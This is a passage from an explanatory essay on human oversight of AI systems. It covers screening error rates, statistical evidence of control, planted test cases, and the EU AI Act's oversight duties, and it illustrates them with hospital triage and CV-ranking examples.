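| Pictures with a tool | Missed without corrections | Missed with corrections |
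|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | 19% | 10% |
| 2% | 31% | 10% |

With the correction key, rarity no longer had a statistically significant effect, though ten people in each group could have been too few to detect a moderate one. Fleck and Mitroff concluded that rarity mattered less than other causes of error. They didn't expect rarity to explain the misses of radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and have time to think.

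Later evidence from a hospital went against them. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the routine work of a breast screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancers remained rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a single session, where half the cases had cancer. They missed 12 percent of the cancers, whereas radiologists had missed 30 percent of the same cancers in routine work, according to WBUR's *Breast Tumors, Like Guns In Luggage, Missed Because They're Rare* (2011). Wolfe cautioned that the planted cancers were not a random sample, so the 30 percent doesn't measure how many cancers radiologists miss in general. The comparison is still informative because the cancers were the same both times.

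Training doesn't prevent this either. Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues (2013), in *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners*, found that new screeners missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar findings about drivers, who are less likely to notice road hazards when hazards are rare. The rarity of each kind of target seems to matter too. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a baggage-screening game in which players found 92 percent of the items that appeared in more than 1 percent of searches, but only 27 percent of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15 percent. A doctor might similarly catch an agent's common mistakes about fitness but overlook a rare one about who counts as a healthcare worker.

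As an agent improves, its violations become rarer and its supervisor may miss a larger share of them. Checking placements isn't the same as searching pictures, but the figures from 2005 illustrate the problem. Suppose a bad agent violates the protocol in 50 percent of placements, and the doctor misses 7 percent of the violations and corrects the rest. The team then adheres in 96.5 percent of placements. If a good agent violates the protocol in 1 percent of placements and the doctor misses 30 percent of those violations, the team adheres in 99.7 percent. Patients are much better off with the good agent, but the doctor supervising it is less able to stop a violation, even though the team's adherence is higher.

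### Adherence without control, and control without adherence

The X-ray machine only displays images, so it and the screener aren't a human-agent team. But adherence can fail to reflect control in the same ways at a checkpoint as on a ward.

| Adherence | Control | At the checkpoint | On the ward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The screener spots a gun and stops the bag | The agent tries to send a severely ill patient home, and the doctor corrects it |
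| Yes | No | The screener is asleep, and nobody brings a gun | The agent follows the protocol, but the doctor couldn't have changed its placements |
| No | Yes | The screener recognises a gun and lets a friend through | The agent wrongly favours a colleague's mother, and the doctor notices but lets it |
| No | No | The screener is asleep, and a passenger brings a gun | The agent misplaces a patient, and the override button doesn't work |

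The sleeping screener at the gun-free checkpoint shows that adherence isn't sufficient for control. If control is a power, the corrupt screener shows that adherence isn't necessary either, since people can have a power without using it.

The argument for holding people responsible needs control to mean being able to steer towards the required result, even if the person doesn't do it. An airport can blame the corrupt screener because he could have stopped the bag, and it would have a weaker case against someone whose screen had gone dark. The definition from perceptual psychology that Van den Bosch and colleagues use, in which a person reaches a goal despite disturbances, suggests a narrower reading. On that reading, control means actually steering towards the required result, so the corrupt screener isn't controlling anything.

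A person can be in control and still fail to follow a guideline, without acting in bad faith. A screener who detects nine guns in ten has a good deal of control but still lets the tenth through. A participant in the triage experiment who held back a bed for someone sicker may also have been in control while breaking the rule.

### How much does adherence prove?

Adherence can still be evidence of control, and probability theory gives a way to calculate how strong this evidence is. The calculation uses odds, so a 50 percent chance of control is odds of 1 to 1, and an 80 percent chance is odds of 4 to 1. After one decision that follows the guideline, the odds are:

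posterior odds of control = prior odds of control × P(adherence given control) / P(adherence without control)

The prior odds express what the hospital believed beforehand, for instance from knowing whether the doctor has time to read each card. The fraction compares how often teams adhere when the person has control with how often they adhere when the person doesn't. If the two rates are equal, the fraction is 1 and adherence doesn't change the odds.

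The figures in this example are invented. Suppose controlled teams adhere in 95 percent of decisions and uncontrolled ones in 50 percent. Each adherent decision then multiplies the odds that a team is controlled by 0.95 / 0.50 = 1.9. If decisions are independent, 16 adherent ones multiply the odds by 1.9^16, or about 29,000. With a better agent, uncontrolled teams might adhere in 94 percent of decisions. Each adherent decision would then multiply the odds by about 1.01, and 16 would multiply them by about 1.2.

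| Adherence without control | Effect of 16 adherent decisions on the odds | Chance of control, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | × 29,000 | Over 99.99% |
| 80% | × 16 | 94% |
| 90% | × 2.4 | 70% |
| 94% | × 1.2 | 54% |
| 97% | × 0.7 | 42% |

The last row is correct, although it looks odd. If the agent would follow the guidelines more often alone than with a doctor who sometimes wrongly overrules it, a perfect record is slight evidence that the doctor isn't doing anything.

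Real records include violations, and one violation can offset the evidence from many adherent decisions. If uncontrolled teams adhere in 94 percent of decisions, a record with one violation in 16 decisions barely changes the odds that a team is controlled. To raise those odds twentyfold, a hospital would need about six decisions from a typical controlled team if uncontrolled teams adhered half the time. If they adhered in 94 percent of decisions, it would need about 3,200, or 200 shifts of 16 patients.

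Even these numbers are too high, because decisions are rarely independent. If ten moderately ill patients arrive in a row and the agent's built-in rule for such patients happens to match the protocol, the agent will place all ten correctly for the same reason. In the extreme case, where the 16 placements must be either all correct or all wrong, they count as a single decision and multiply the odds by at most 1.9.

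Van den Bosch and colleagues accept that a team can adhere by coincidence, but reply that "systematic and sustained alignment with norms" generally demonstrates normative control. This is true of the team in the first row of the table. An agent that would get half the placements wrong by itself doesn't get them all right for weeks by luck, so somebody must be correcting it. In the fourth row, the adherence is just as systematic and sustained, but the agent alone would have produced almost all of it. Sustained adherence rules out luck, but it doesn't rule out a well-built agent following the protocol without the doctor's help. It is therefore evidence of control only where the agent would fail alone, and that evidence weakens as the agent improves.

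In the fourth row, the record of adherence supports the claim that the developer or the hospital had control, because people built the agent to follow the protocol and the hospital chose it. This fits Wood's view that people can exercise control before a machine starts. But Van den Bosch and colleagues set out to assess the doctor on the ward, and this argument doesn't show that the doctor had control.

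Their definition of control suggests a better defence. If control means getting a result despite disturbances, a long run of adherence is stronger evidence of control when there were disturbances during it. A team that kept to the protocol through a software fault, a sudden rush of patients and a change in the rules gives better evidence than a team that kept to it through a quiet month, because an uncontrolled team would probably have slipped under those disturbances. A hospital that can't wait for a disturbance can create one, as airports do by planting threats.

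### Who decides what counts as adherence?

An airport knows the right answer for every threat image it plants, because its own software added the gun to the X-ray image of the bag. A hospital usually lacks this advantage. When a protocol is imprecise, someone must judge whether a placement followed it, so the adherence rate is only as reliable as that judgement.

The triage experiment relied on a single nurse for this. Medicine has the same difficulty even with questions that sound more factual. Wolfe (2016), in *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, says researchers may need a panel of radiologists to agree on what an image shows, and that it is surprisingly hard to get them to agree that a "normal" chest X-ray contains nothing suspicious. In ordinary practice, the image may never get a second look, because a patient whose cancer the radiologist missed may never come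 back.

Having several experts helps only if someone measures how far they agree, and the percentage of cases on which they agree can flatter them. Suppose two nurses review the same placements, each accepts 90 percent of them as following the protocol, and they give the same verdict on 85 percent. This sounds reassuring. But two people who accepted 90 percent of placements at random would agree on 82 percent of them (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). The psychologist Jacob Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

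kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the two nurses, kappa is 0.03 / 0.18, or about 0.17, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. They agree mostly about the placements nobody would question. Of the placements that at least one nurse considered a violation, both considered only one in seven a violation.

Errors in the standard also weaken the evidence of control. The invented team described earlier adheres in 95 percent of decisions with control and 50 percent without. If the expert mislabels one decision in ten at random, in either direction, the recorded rates become 86 percent and 50 percent. Sixteen decisions that the expert marks as adherent then multiply the odds of control by about 5,900 instead of 29,000.

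When nobody knows the true answers, statisticians can still estimate each expert's error rate from the pattern of agreement among several experts. The usual method assumes that the experts err independently. *Latent Class Analysis of Diagnostic Tests* (Torrance, 1994) examines what happens to the estimates when this assumption is false. Nurses who trained together, for example, could easily share a mistaken reading of "on duty". Their agreement would then look like accuracy, and only the authority that issued the protocol could correct them.

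A single expert's standard may also shift. When targets are rare, people usually become more reluctant to report one. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, contrasts this with an effect in which people start to count milder cases as targets once clear ones become scarce. A reviewer who sees hardly any clear violations might therefore miss some, or start to treat small irregularities as violations. Mixing some of the reviewer's old cases into each batch would show whether the reviewer still judges them the same way.

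Leaving out the cases on which experts disagree would make the adherence rate more trustworthy, but the rate would then cover mainly easy cases. In these cases, the agent is most likely to follow the protocol by itself, and adherence is least informative about the doctor.

### Planting violations

A hospital could copy the airports by having the software occasionally show the doctor a placement that clearly breaks the protocol, such as sending a severely ill patient home while intensive care has free beds. The software would prevent the placement from taking effect and record whether the doctor objected.

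A few such tests can be stronger evidence of control than a long record of adherence. Suppose a doctor in control catches 80 percent of planted violations and an inattentive one catches 10 percent (these figures are invented too). Each catch multiplies the odds of control by 8, and three independent catches multiply them by 512. Ranking doctors would take far more tests. Buser and colleagues needed around 100 images per screener to reach even modest reliability. If a hospital planted violations among 3 percent of its placements, a doctor who saw 16 patients a shift would need about 200 shifts to see 100 of them.

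Planting cases more often would speed this up, but it would also change what the hospital was measuring, because people are more likely to catch a violation when violations are more common. Evans and colleagues avoided this by spreading their cases over nine months. The planted cases must also look real, because a doctor who learns to recognise invented patients would score well without checking the real ones. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners found about a third of inserted images unrealistic.

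The hospital would also have to plant correct placements that look odd, or a doctor who overruled everything would get full marks. Any violations it planted would have to be clear, because nobody can score a doctor's response to a case on which the experts disagree. The test therefore leaves out the cases in which people's judgement is supposed to be most useful.

Airports also hope that planted weapons will keep screeners alert, but the evidence for this is less encouraging than the evidence for planting as a measurement. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven experiments on helping people find rare targets, for example by having them work in pairs or slow down. Only occasional bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and these also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did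 not improve detection over having each scan screened twice. A hospital that wants fewer violations may do better to pay a second doctor than to plant test cases.

### Changing the guideline

Suppose the issuing authority withdraws the priority for healthcare workers infected on duty. If only the doctor hears about the change and the team's placements change accordingly, the doctor must have caused the new placements. An agent that merely happened to match the old protocol would keep matching it. This tests whether the team would have behaved differently under a different norm, which is close to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition.

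The test works only if the new rule can reach the agent only through the doctor. In practice, the supplier would probably update the agent directly. The placements would then change on the right day even if the doctor was on holiday, and the test would show that the supplier had control.

No authority should change a real triage protocol just to test a hospital, since patients would get or lose beds because of an experiment. The hospital could use a simulation, where people may behave differently, or wait for a genuine revision, which may come once in several years. A failure would also be hard to interpret, because the doctor may have no power over the agent or may not be used to the new rule yet.

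Passing also shows only that a team can adopt a new rule. A doctor might pass by changing one setting before a shift but still be unable to stop a wrong placement during the shift.

### Running the agent without the doctor

The evidence formula depends heavily on how often the team would adhere without control. A hospital can estimate this by having the agent place patients alone, using the records of earlier patients so that nobody goes home or to intensive care because of the result. If the agent adheres in half of the cases alone and in 95 percent with the doctor, the doctor is evidently making a difference.

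Small differences take much longer to detect. With the good agent described earlier, the team adhered in 99.7 percent of placements, and the agent alone would adhere in 99 percent. The hospital would need roughly 2,000 patients in each of two separate groups to detect this difference reliably. It would need fewer if it ran the agent on the same patients the team placed, but the comparison would soon become less exact, because once the agent gives a bed to someone the doctor sent to the ward, it has different beds left for later patients.

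The hospital must also decide what "without the doctor" means. If the doctor gave the agent instructions before the shift, the agent's performance alone still includes some of the doctor's influence. The autonomous agent in the triage experiment had this problem because it was following a participant's preferences. Resetting the agent to its original settings would remove that influence, but then the hospital would be testing an agent it doesn't use.

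A more basic limitation is that the test measures how much a person contributes, and a person can have the power to stop violations without having had any to stop. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal has control over the car even during a lesson in which the pupil makes no mistakes, but running that lesson again without the instructor would show no difference. The test can therefore show that adherence is poor evidence of the doctor's control, but it can't show that the doctor has none.

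### Recording reasons at the time

A doctor's own explanations can also be evidence of control. A doctor who writes "moderately ill, infected on duty, ward bed free" has linked the placement to the protocol. If the agent had proposed something else, the note would also show why the doctor overruled it. Notes made during the shift are more trustworthy than reasons given afterwards, but writing them interrupts the work.

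Software could record what the doctor looked at without asking the doctor anything. Wolfe describes a traditional classification that uses eye tracking to sort radiologists' errors into three kinds. The radiologist never looks at the tumour, looks at it for less than about half a second, or examines it at length and still doesn't report it. The three kinds are supposed to be about equally common. Wolfe also describes an experiment in which researchers put a picture of a gorilla into a lung scan, and only 4 of 24 radiologists reported it. A log showing that the doctor opened every patient's card would therefore be weak evidence that the doctor had judged every placement.

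Written reasons have a similar weakness if the agent explains its proposals, because a busy doctor can paste the explanation into the notes. The hospital could prevent this by having the doctor choose a placement and give a reason before seeing the agent's proposal, but if the doctor did this for every patient, the agent would save hardly any time. Doing it for one patient in twenty would take much less time, but the doctor shouldn't be able to tell in advance which patient it will be. Even a good reason shows only that the doctor understood the protocol. If the override button doesn't work, the doctor can explain why a placement is wrong and still be unable to change it.

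## The EU AI Act: a law that assigns oversight to people

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, turns human responsibility into legal duties. It sorts AI systems by risk and sets the strictest requirements for those it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because they are products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices and lifts, or safety components of such products. Others are high-risk because of what people use them for. Annex III of the Act lists these uses, which include choosing whom to hire, deciding who gets a loan and triaging emergency patients, so the agent on the ward would probably be high-risk.

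Oversight involves three parties: the provider, which develops the system and puts it on the market; the deployer, which is the organisation that uses it, such as a hospital or an employer; and the overseer, the person the deployer chooses to watch it. Legislators never adopted the idea of electronic persons, and under the Act only a "natural person" can be an overseer, however well another AI system might do the job.

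### What Articles 14 and 26 require

Article 14 is about design. Providers must build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The European Commission's *Article 14*, a page of its online edition of the amended Act, lists five things the overseer must be able to do:

1. understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results
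2. remain aware that people tend to rely too much on such systems, which is called automation bias
3. interpret the output correctly
4. decide not to use the system in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
5. interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar that brings it to a safe halt

Providers have to enable all this only "as appropriate and proportionate". They can build the necessary measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out.

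Human oversight under the Act is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on accuracy and data. The overseer's task therefore resembles normative control, but it aims to prevent harm rather than to follow one particular guideline. The overseer is also meant to be an additional safeguard, whereas Uber made its driver in Tempe the main one.

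In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz and colleagues compare the Act with their conditions for real oversight, which Longo borrowed. The powers to override and stop a system correspond to causal power and self-control, and the requirement to understand it corresponds to access to knowledge. None of the five abilities the Act lists corresponds to the remaining condition, that the overseer has fitting intentions. A recruiter could have all five, see that a tool discriminates, and be happy with the result.

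Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, such as picking a banned visitor out of a crowd by comparing faces with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. If each of them wrongly accepts 30 percent of false matches (an invented figure) and their errors are independent, both will accept only 9 percent. If both make the same mistake because the image is poorly lit, the second check adds much less. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for police, migration, border control and asylum where they consider two checks disproportionate, although a false match can do serious harm in these areas.

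The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary" competence, training and authority, and to support them. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think that using the system as instructed poses a risk, they must tell the provider and the authorities and suspend its use.

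The two articles name two of the four conditions for making a supervisor responsible, authority and competence, and provide for a third, information. They don't mention the fourth, time, though a regulator could reasonably count it as part of "support". Under that reading, a doctor with forty seconds per patient would have a legal complaint against the hospital as well as an ethical one.

Legislators have relaxed the general requirement on AI literacy, so organisations now have to support their staff in developing it but need not guarantee any particular level. Organisations must still train the people who oversee high-risk systems, and these overseers must still have the "necessary" competence.

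### Who pays if oversight fails

The Act assigns oversight to a person but holds organisations liable. Member states must set penalties for infringements by "operators", a term that covers providers, deployers, importers and distributors but not the employee who oversees the system. The exception is someone who is both deployer and overseer, such as a doctor in private practice who buys a triage agent and supervises it alone.

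Standard Intelligence, a compliance vendor, puts the maximum fine for a deployer that breaches Article 26 at €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. The higher maximum that lawyers often quote, €35 million or 7 percent, is for prohibited practices such as social scoring. A public hospital may pay nothing, because each member state decides how far to fine its own public bodies.

National authorities will supervise most deployers. If the same company or group of companies makes both a general-purpose model and the system built on it, the Commission's AI Office will normally supervise that system's provider instead.

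This arrangement closes part of the gap, described in the accountability strand, between the organisation and the individual on shift. Under the Act, a hospital that names a doctor to oversee the system must also give the doctor what the job requires, and is in breach if it doesn't.

This protection is limited, however, because neither article prevents an employer from disciplining the overseer or a prosecutor from charging her under national criminal law. Vasquez was convicted of an ordinary criminal offence. An overseer could use Article 26 to argue in her defence that she never had the training or authority the law required, but this is harder to argue when her employer has documented her training well.

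### Dates, guidelines and missing standards

Both articles were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI came into force six days earlier and postponed them. Under the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to systems that are high-risk because of product safety law. The main reasons given in the amendment are delays in producing technical standards and setting up national authorities. The new dates are fixed, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to count on another delay if the standards are late again.

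Older systems may remain exempt for much longer. If a provider first sells a ranking tool in November 2027, the high-risk rules will apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Copies of the same type and model are exempt too, even if sold years later. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, but those for private employers have no such deadline. Because software changes often, much will depend on which updates count as significant.

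There is little official guidance on oversight itself. In May 2026, more than three months late, the Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. The draft covers only classification (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*), and guidance on how to comply is to follow. The amendment requires the Commission's future guidelines to cover Articles 14 and 26. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has already published its own guide to Article 14, *Human oversight guideline*.

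The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC have been working on a framework for trustworthy AI, and the international bodies ISO and IEC on standard 42105. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, expected both to inform the testing of oversight. Until such standards exist, the Act's oversight requirement is itself imprecise, and a deployer has to decide what "effectively" and "necessary" mean.

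### A tool that ranks job applicants

Suppose a supermarket chain gets 800 applications for 20 warehouse jobs. It buys a tool that gives every CV a score from 0 to 100. A recruiter, Ines, reads the 60 highest-scoring CVs and invites 40 people to an interview. The chain's hiring policy forbids marking applicants down for time spent caring for children, but the tool has learned to give low scores to CVs with gaps in employment.

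The tool is almost certainly high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example, and Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026) lists candidate-ranking tools as a typical case.

The chain can't avoid the high-risk classification by pointing out that Ines makes the decisions. The draft guidelines state that human involvement "has no effect on the classification of the system as high-risk", a passage quoted in Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026). The law firm Cuatrecasas explains that human oversight is a condition for complying with the high-risk rules, so it can't also exempt a system from them. If it could, the employer could escape the rules on effective oversight by having somebody sign off on every ranking without reading it.

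The articles don't prescribe what evidence each party must produce, but the following would be reasonable.

| Party | Duty | What it would have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Provider (software company) | Design the tool so that a person can effectively oversee it | Recruiters can see why a CV scored low, open CVs below the cut and change the order. The instructions describe known weaknesses |
| Deployer (supermarket chain) | Assign a competent, trained overseer with authority and support, and monitor the tool | Ines's training, her written authority to reject a ranking, the hours set aside for it, the logs, and what the chain did about problems |
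| Overseer (Ines) | None towards the regulator, only the task her employer gives her | Nothing on her own account, though her employer's case may depend on her notes |

Ines could have excellent training and a working stop button and still miss the fault, because she sees only the top 60 CVs, which are all good, and most of the parents whom the tool marked down rank lower. To oversee a ranking, she also needs to see a sample of the people it rejects. If the tool shows only the top of the list, the provider has arguably breached Article 14. If the tool shows everything but the chain gives Ines only ten minutes to review it, the chain has arguably breached Article 26.

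If the chain had instead built its own agent to sift CVs, or sold a bought tool under its own brand, it could count as the provider and take on those duties as well, according to Data Protection Report. This could surprise an employer that only wrote some instructions for a general-purpose chatbot.

The chain must also tell the applicants that it is using the tool on them. If it uses the tool to rank its own employees for promotion, it must first inform them and their representatives.

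### Checklists and experiments

Langer and colleagues describe a range of methods an inspector could use to find out whether Ines's oversight is effective, from checklists to experiments.

A checklist turns the Act's requirements into items that an auditor can tick off. Examples include whether someone has told the overseer that people tend to overtrust AI, whether she has had adequate training, and whether there is a stop button. An auditor can verify these easily and catch a company that has done nothing. The IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that in practice companies point to an organisational chart and assume that is enough. But the chain could tick every item after showing Ines a few slides, and the inspector would still not know whether she notices a bad ranking.

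Checklists are also hard to make exhaustive. Langer and colleagues mention that one could add items about the overseer's skills or the maximum length of a shift, with no natural end to the list. It is unclear how often an auditor should repeat the check.

An experiment measures whether overseers detect wrong outputs and correct them. The chain could plant errors, as airports do, and count how many Ines catches. It could also compare two versions of the screen to see which helps recruiters more.

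Such tests soon become expensive. If Ines catches 16 of 20 planted errors, her true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58 to 92 percent. If she catches 80 of 100, the range is still about 71 to 87 percent. The chain would also need someone who can design and interpret the study, and the result might not carry over to another recruiter, another kind of job or the next version of the tool. Langer and colleagues worry particularly about small businesses, which can't afford compliance departments and may put off using AI because they don't know what the law requires.

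Sometimes the right answer depends on how fairness is defined. Suppose half of the older applicants and a quarter of the younger ones have the forklift licence that the job requires. If the chain invites everyone with a licence, it invites older applicants at twice the rate. If it invites both groups at the same rate, it must turn away some older people with a licence or invite some younger ones without. Each policy is fair by one definition and unfair by another, so the tester has to choose a definition before scoring Ines's corrections.

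Langer and colleagues suggest combining the methods, for example by running an experiment when a checklist gives no clear result. But the most worrying case is when the checklist gives a clear result and the oversight doesn't work. The logs might offer a better reason to run an experiment. If Ines has never changed a ranking in a thousand vacancies, either the tool is very good or she isn't really checking it, and a short experiment could help to tell which.

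Sharing the work would also reduce the cost. A provider could test once whether typical recruiters can spot errors on its screen, and all its customers could use the result. Each employer would then only have to check that its own recruiters have the time and training assumed in the provider's test.

The lack of standards also makes evasion easier. Langer and colleagues note that almost any arrangement could count as compliant, especially if auditors accept explanations that a company invents afterwards. Asking the chain to record in advance which errors Ines should catch, and how often, would prevent much of this.

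### Do overseers correct bad outputs?

Ben Green, who studies algorithms and public policy, criticized the whole approach before the Act was finished. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that the evidence contradicts their assumption that people can do the overseeing. In his view, such policies do harm by making faulty algorithms look acceptable and letting agencies and vendors shift the blame onto the overseer. He proposed requiring agencies to first justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that the planned oversight works, and then get public approval.

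Later experiments on hiring mostly support his pessimism about overseers. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Kyra Wilson and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose between applicants for 16 occupations. The CVs were matched for quality and indicated each applicant's race through names and memberships. Without AI advice, or with advice that showed no racial preference, people chose applicants of all groups equally often. When a simulated AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, up to 90 percent of the time.

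Since the applicants were about equally good, following the AI in any one case was not clearly a mistake. The unfairness appears only across many decisions. A recruiter who sees one shortlist at a time may be unable to notice it, however attentive she is.

*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025), a study from the Commission's own research centre, reports an experiment with 1,400 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. They were as likely to follow an AI that discriminated as one programmed to be fair, so their oversight didn't prevent the discrimination. Their decisions showed less gender bias when they used the fair AI. In interviews, participants put their company's interests before fairness and said they needed guidance on when to override a recommendation.

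The participants are the people whom deployers would assign as overseers, so this study is stronger evidence than one with volunteers from the general public. It also illustrates a gap in Article 14, which sets no condition on overseers' intentions. An overseer who thinks her job is to fill vacancies quickly won't use her power to override for the purpose legislators had in mind. However, the participants were in an experiment, and recruiters who expect complaints from real applicants may take more care.

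Article 14 requires that overseers be made aware of automation bias. Johann Laux and Hannah Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025), doubt that awareness is enough, because overreliance also depends on the system's design and on working conditions. Wilson and colleagues found that taking a short test of unconscious racial associations beforehand made people 13 percent more likely to choose applicants who didn't fit common stereotypes. This is encouraging, but the test concerned race rather than trust in machines, and the effect of taking it once might not last.

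The people in Wilson's and Gaudeul's experiments, like those who supervised the firefighting agents, could disagree with a machine but often didn't. Article 14's fourth and fifth abilities, to override the system's output and to stop the system, are therefore of little use without the first three, which are to understand the system, stay aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly.

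If people follow a fair tool and an unfair one equally readily, the tool's quality matters more for applicants than the overseer does. This supports the Act's order of priorities, in which the provider must reduce the risks before the overseer deals with those that remain. It also suggests that the chain shouldn't leave it to Ines to detect discrimination. Comparing the tool's scores for hundreds of parents and non-parents would reveal the problem far more reliably than she could by reading 60 CVs, and it would fit the deployer's separate duty to monitor the system. Ines could then act on the result.

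### A contact, a power to stop and a record

Assigned oversight can still be worth having even if overseers rarely spot errors on their own. Its defenders can point out that it provides someone to complain to, someone who can stop the system, and a record of what happened.

Complaints help people find rare errors, which they are bad at spotting on their own. Suppose an applicant writes that the tool must have missed her five years in a warehouse because she listed them under "family business". Ines no longer has to search 800 CVs for the error. She can easily check this one against the job description, and she has the authority to correct the ranking.

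The two articles only partly secure this. The chain must tell applicants that it is using the tool, but not who oversees the tool or how to reach that person. People can complain to a public authority (in Germany, the Federal Network Agency, according to Legal 500), but that is a slow way to correct a shortlist for a job that starts next month. An employer that wanted the benefit would put Ines's contact details in the rejection email.

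Being able to stop a system is more useful for some systems than for others. Stopping the ranking tool is safe and causes little disruption, because recruiters can go back to reading CVs. A driver who has to take over a car has perhaps two seconds to do it. On the ward, stopping the agent during a rush could leave patients waiting while the doctor catches up, so the hospital needs a plan for working without it. In each case, somebody must first know that something is wrong, and a stop button doesn't help them find out.

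The logs let others find out afterwards what happened, as the data tapes from the Vincennes did. But the Act only requires the chain to keep them for at least six months. If a newspaper reveals a year later that the tool gave parents lower scores, the logs that would identify the affected applicants may be gone, unless another law required the chain to keep them longer.

Green could correctly reply that an employer can have a complaints address, an off switch and a log without claiming that anyone is overseeing the tool. But someone must be allowed to act on the complaints and to use the off switch without getting into trouble. Article 26 requires the employer to give a particular person that authority. That is a good reason to assign Ines the task, but it gives little reason to assume that she will catch the tool's mistakes.
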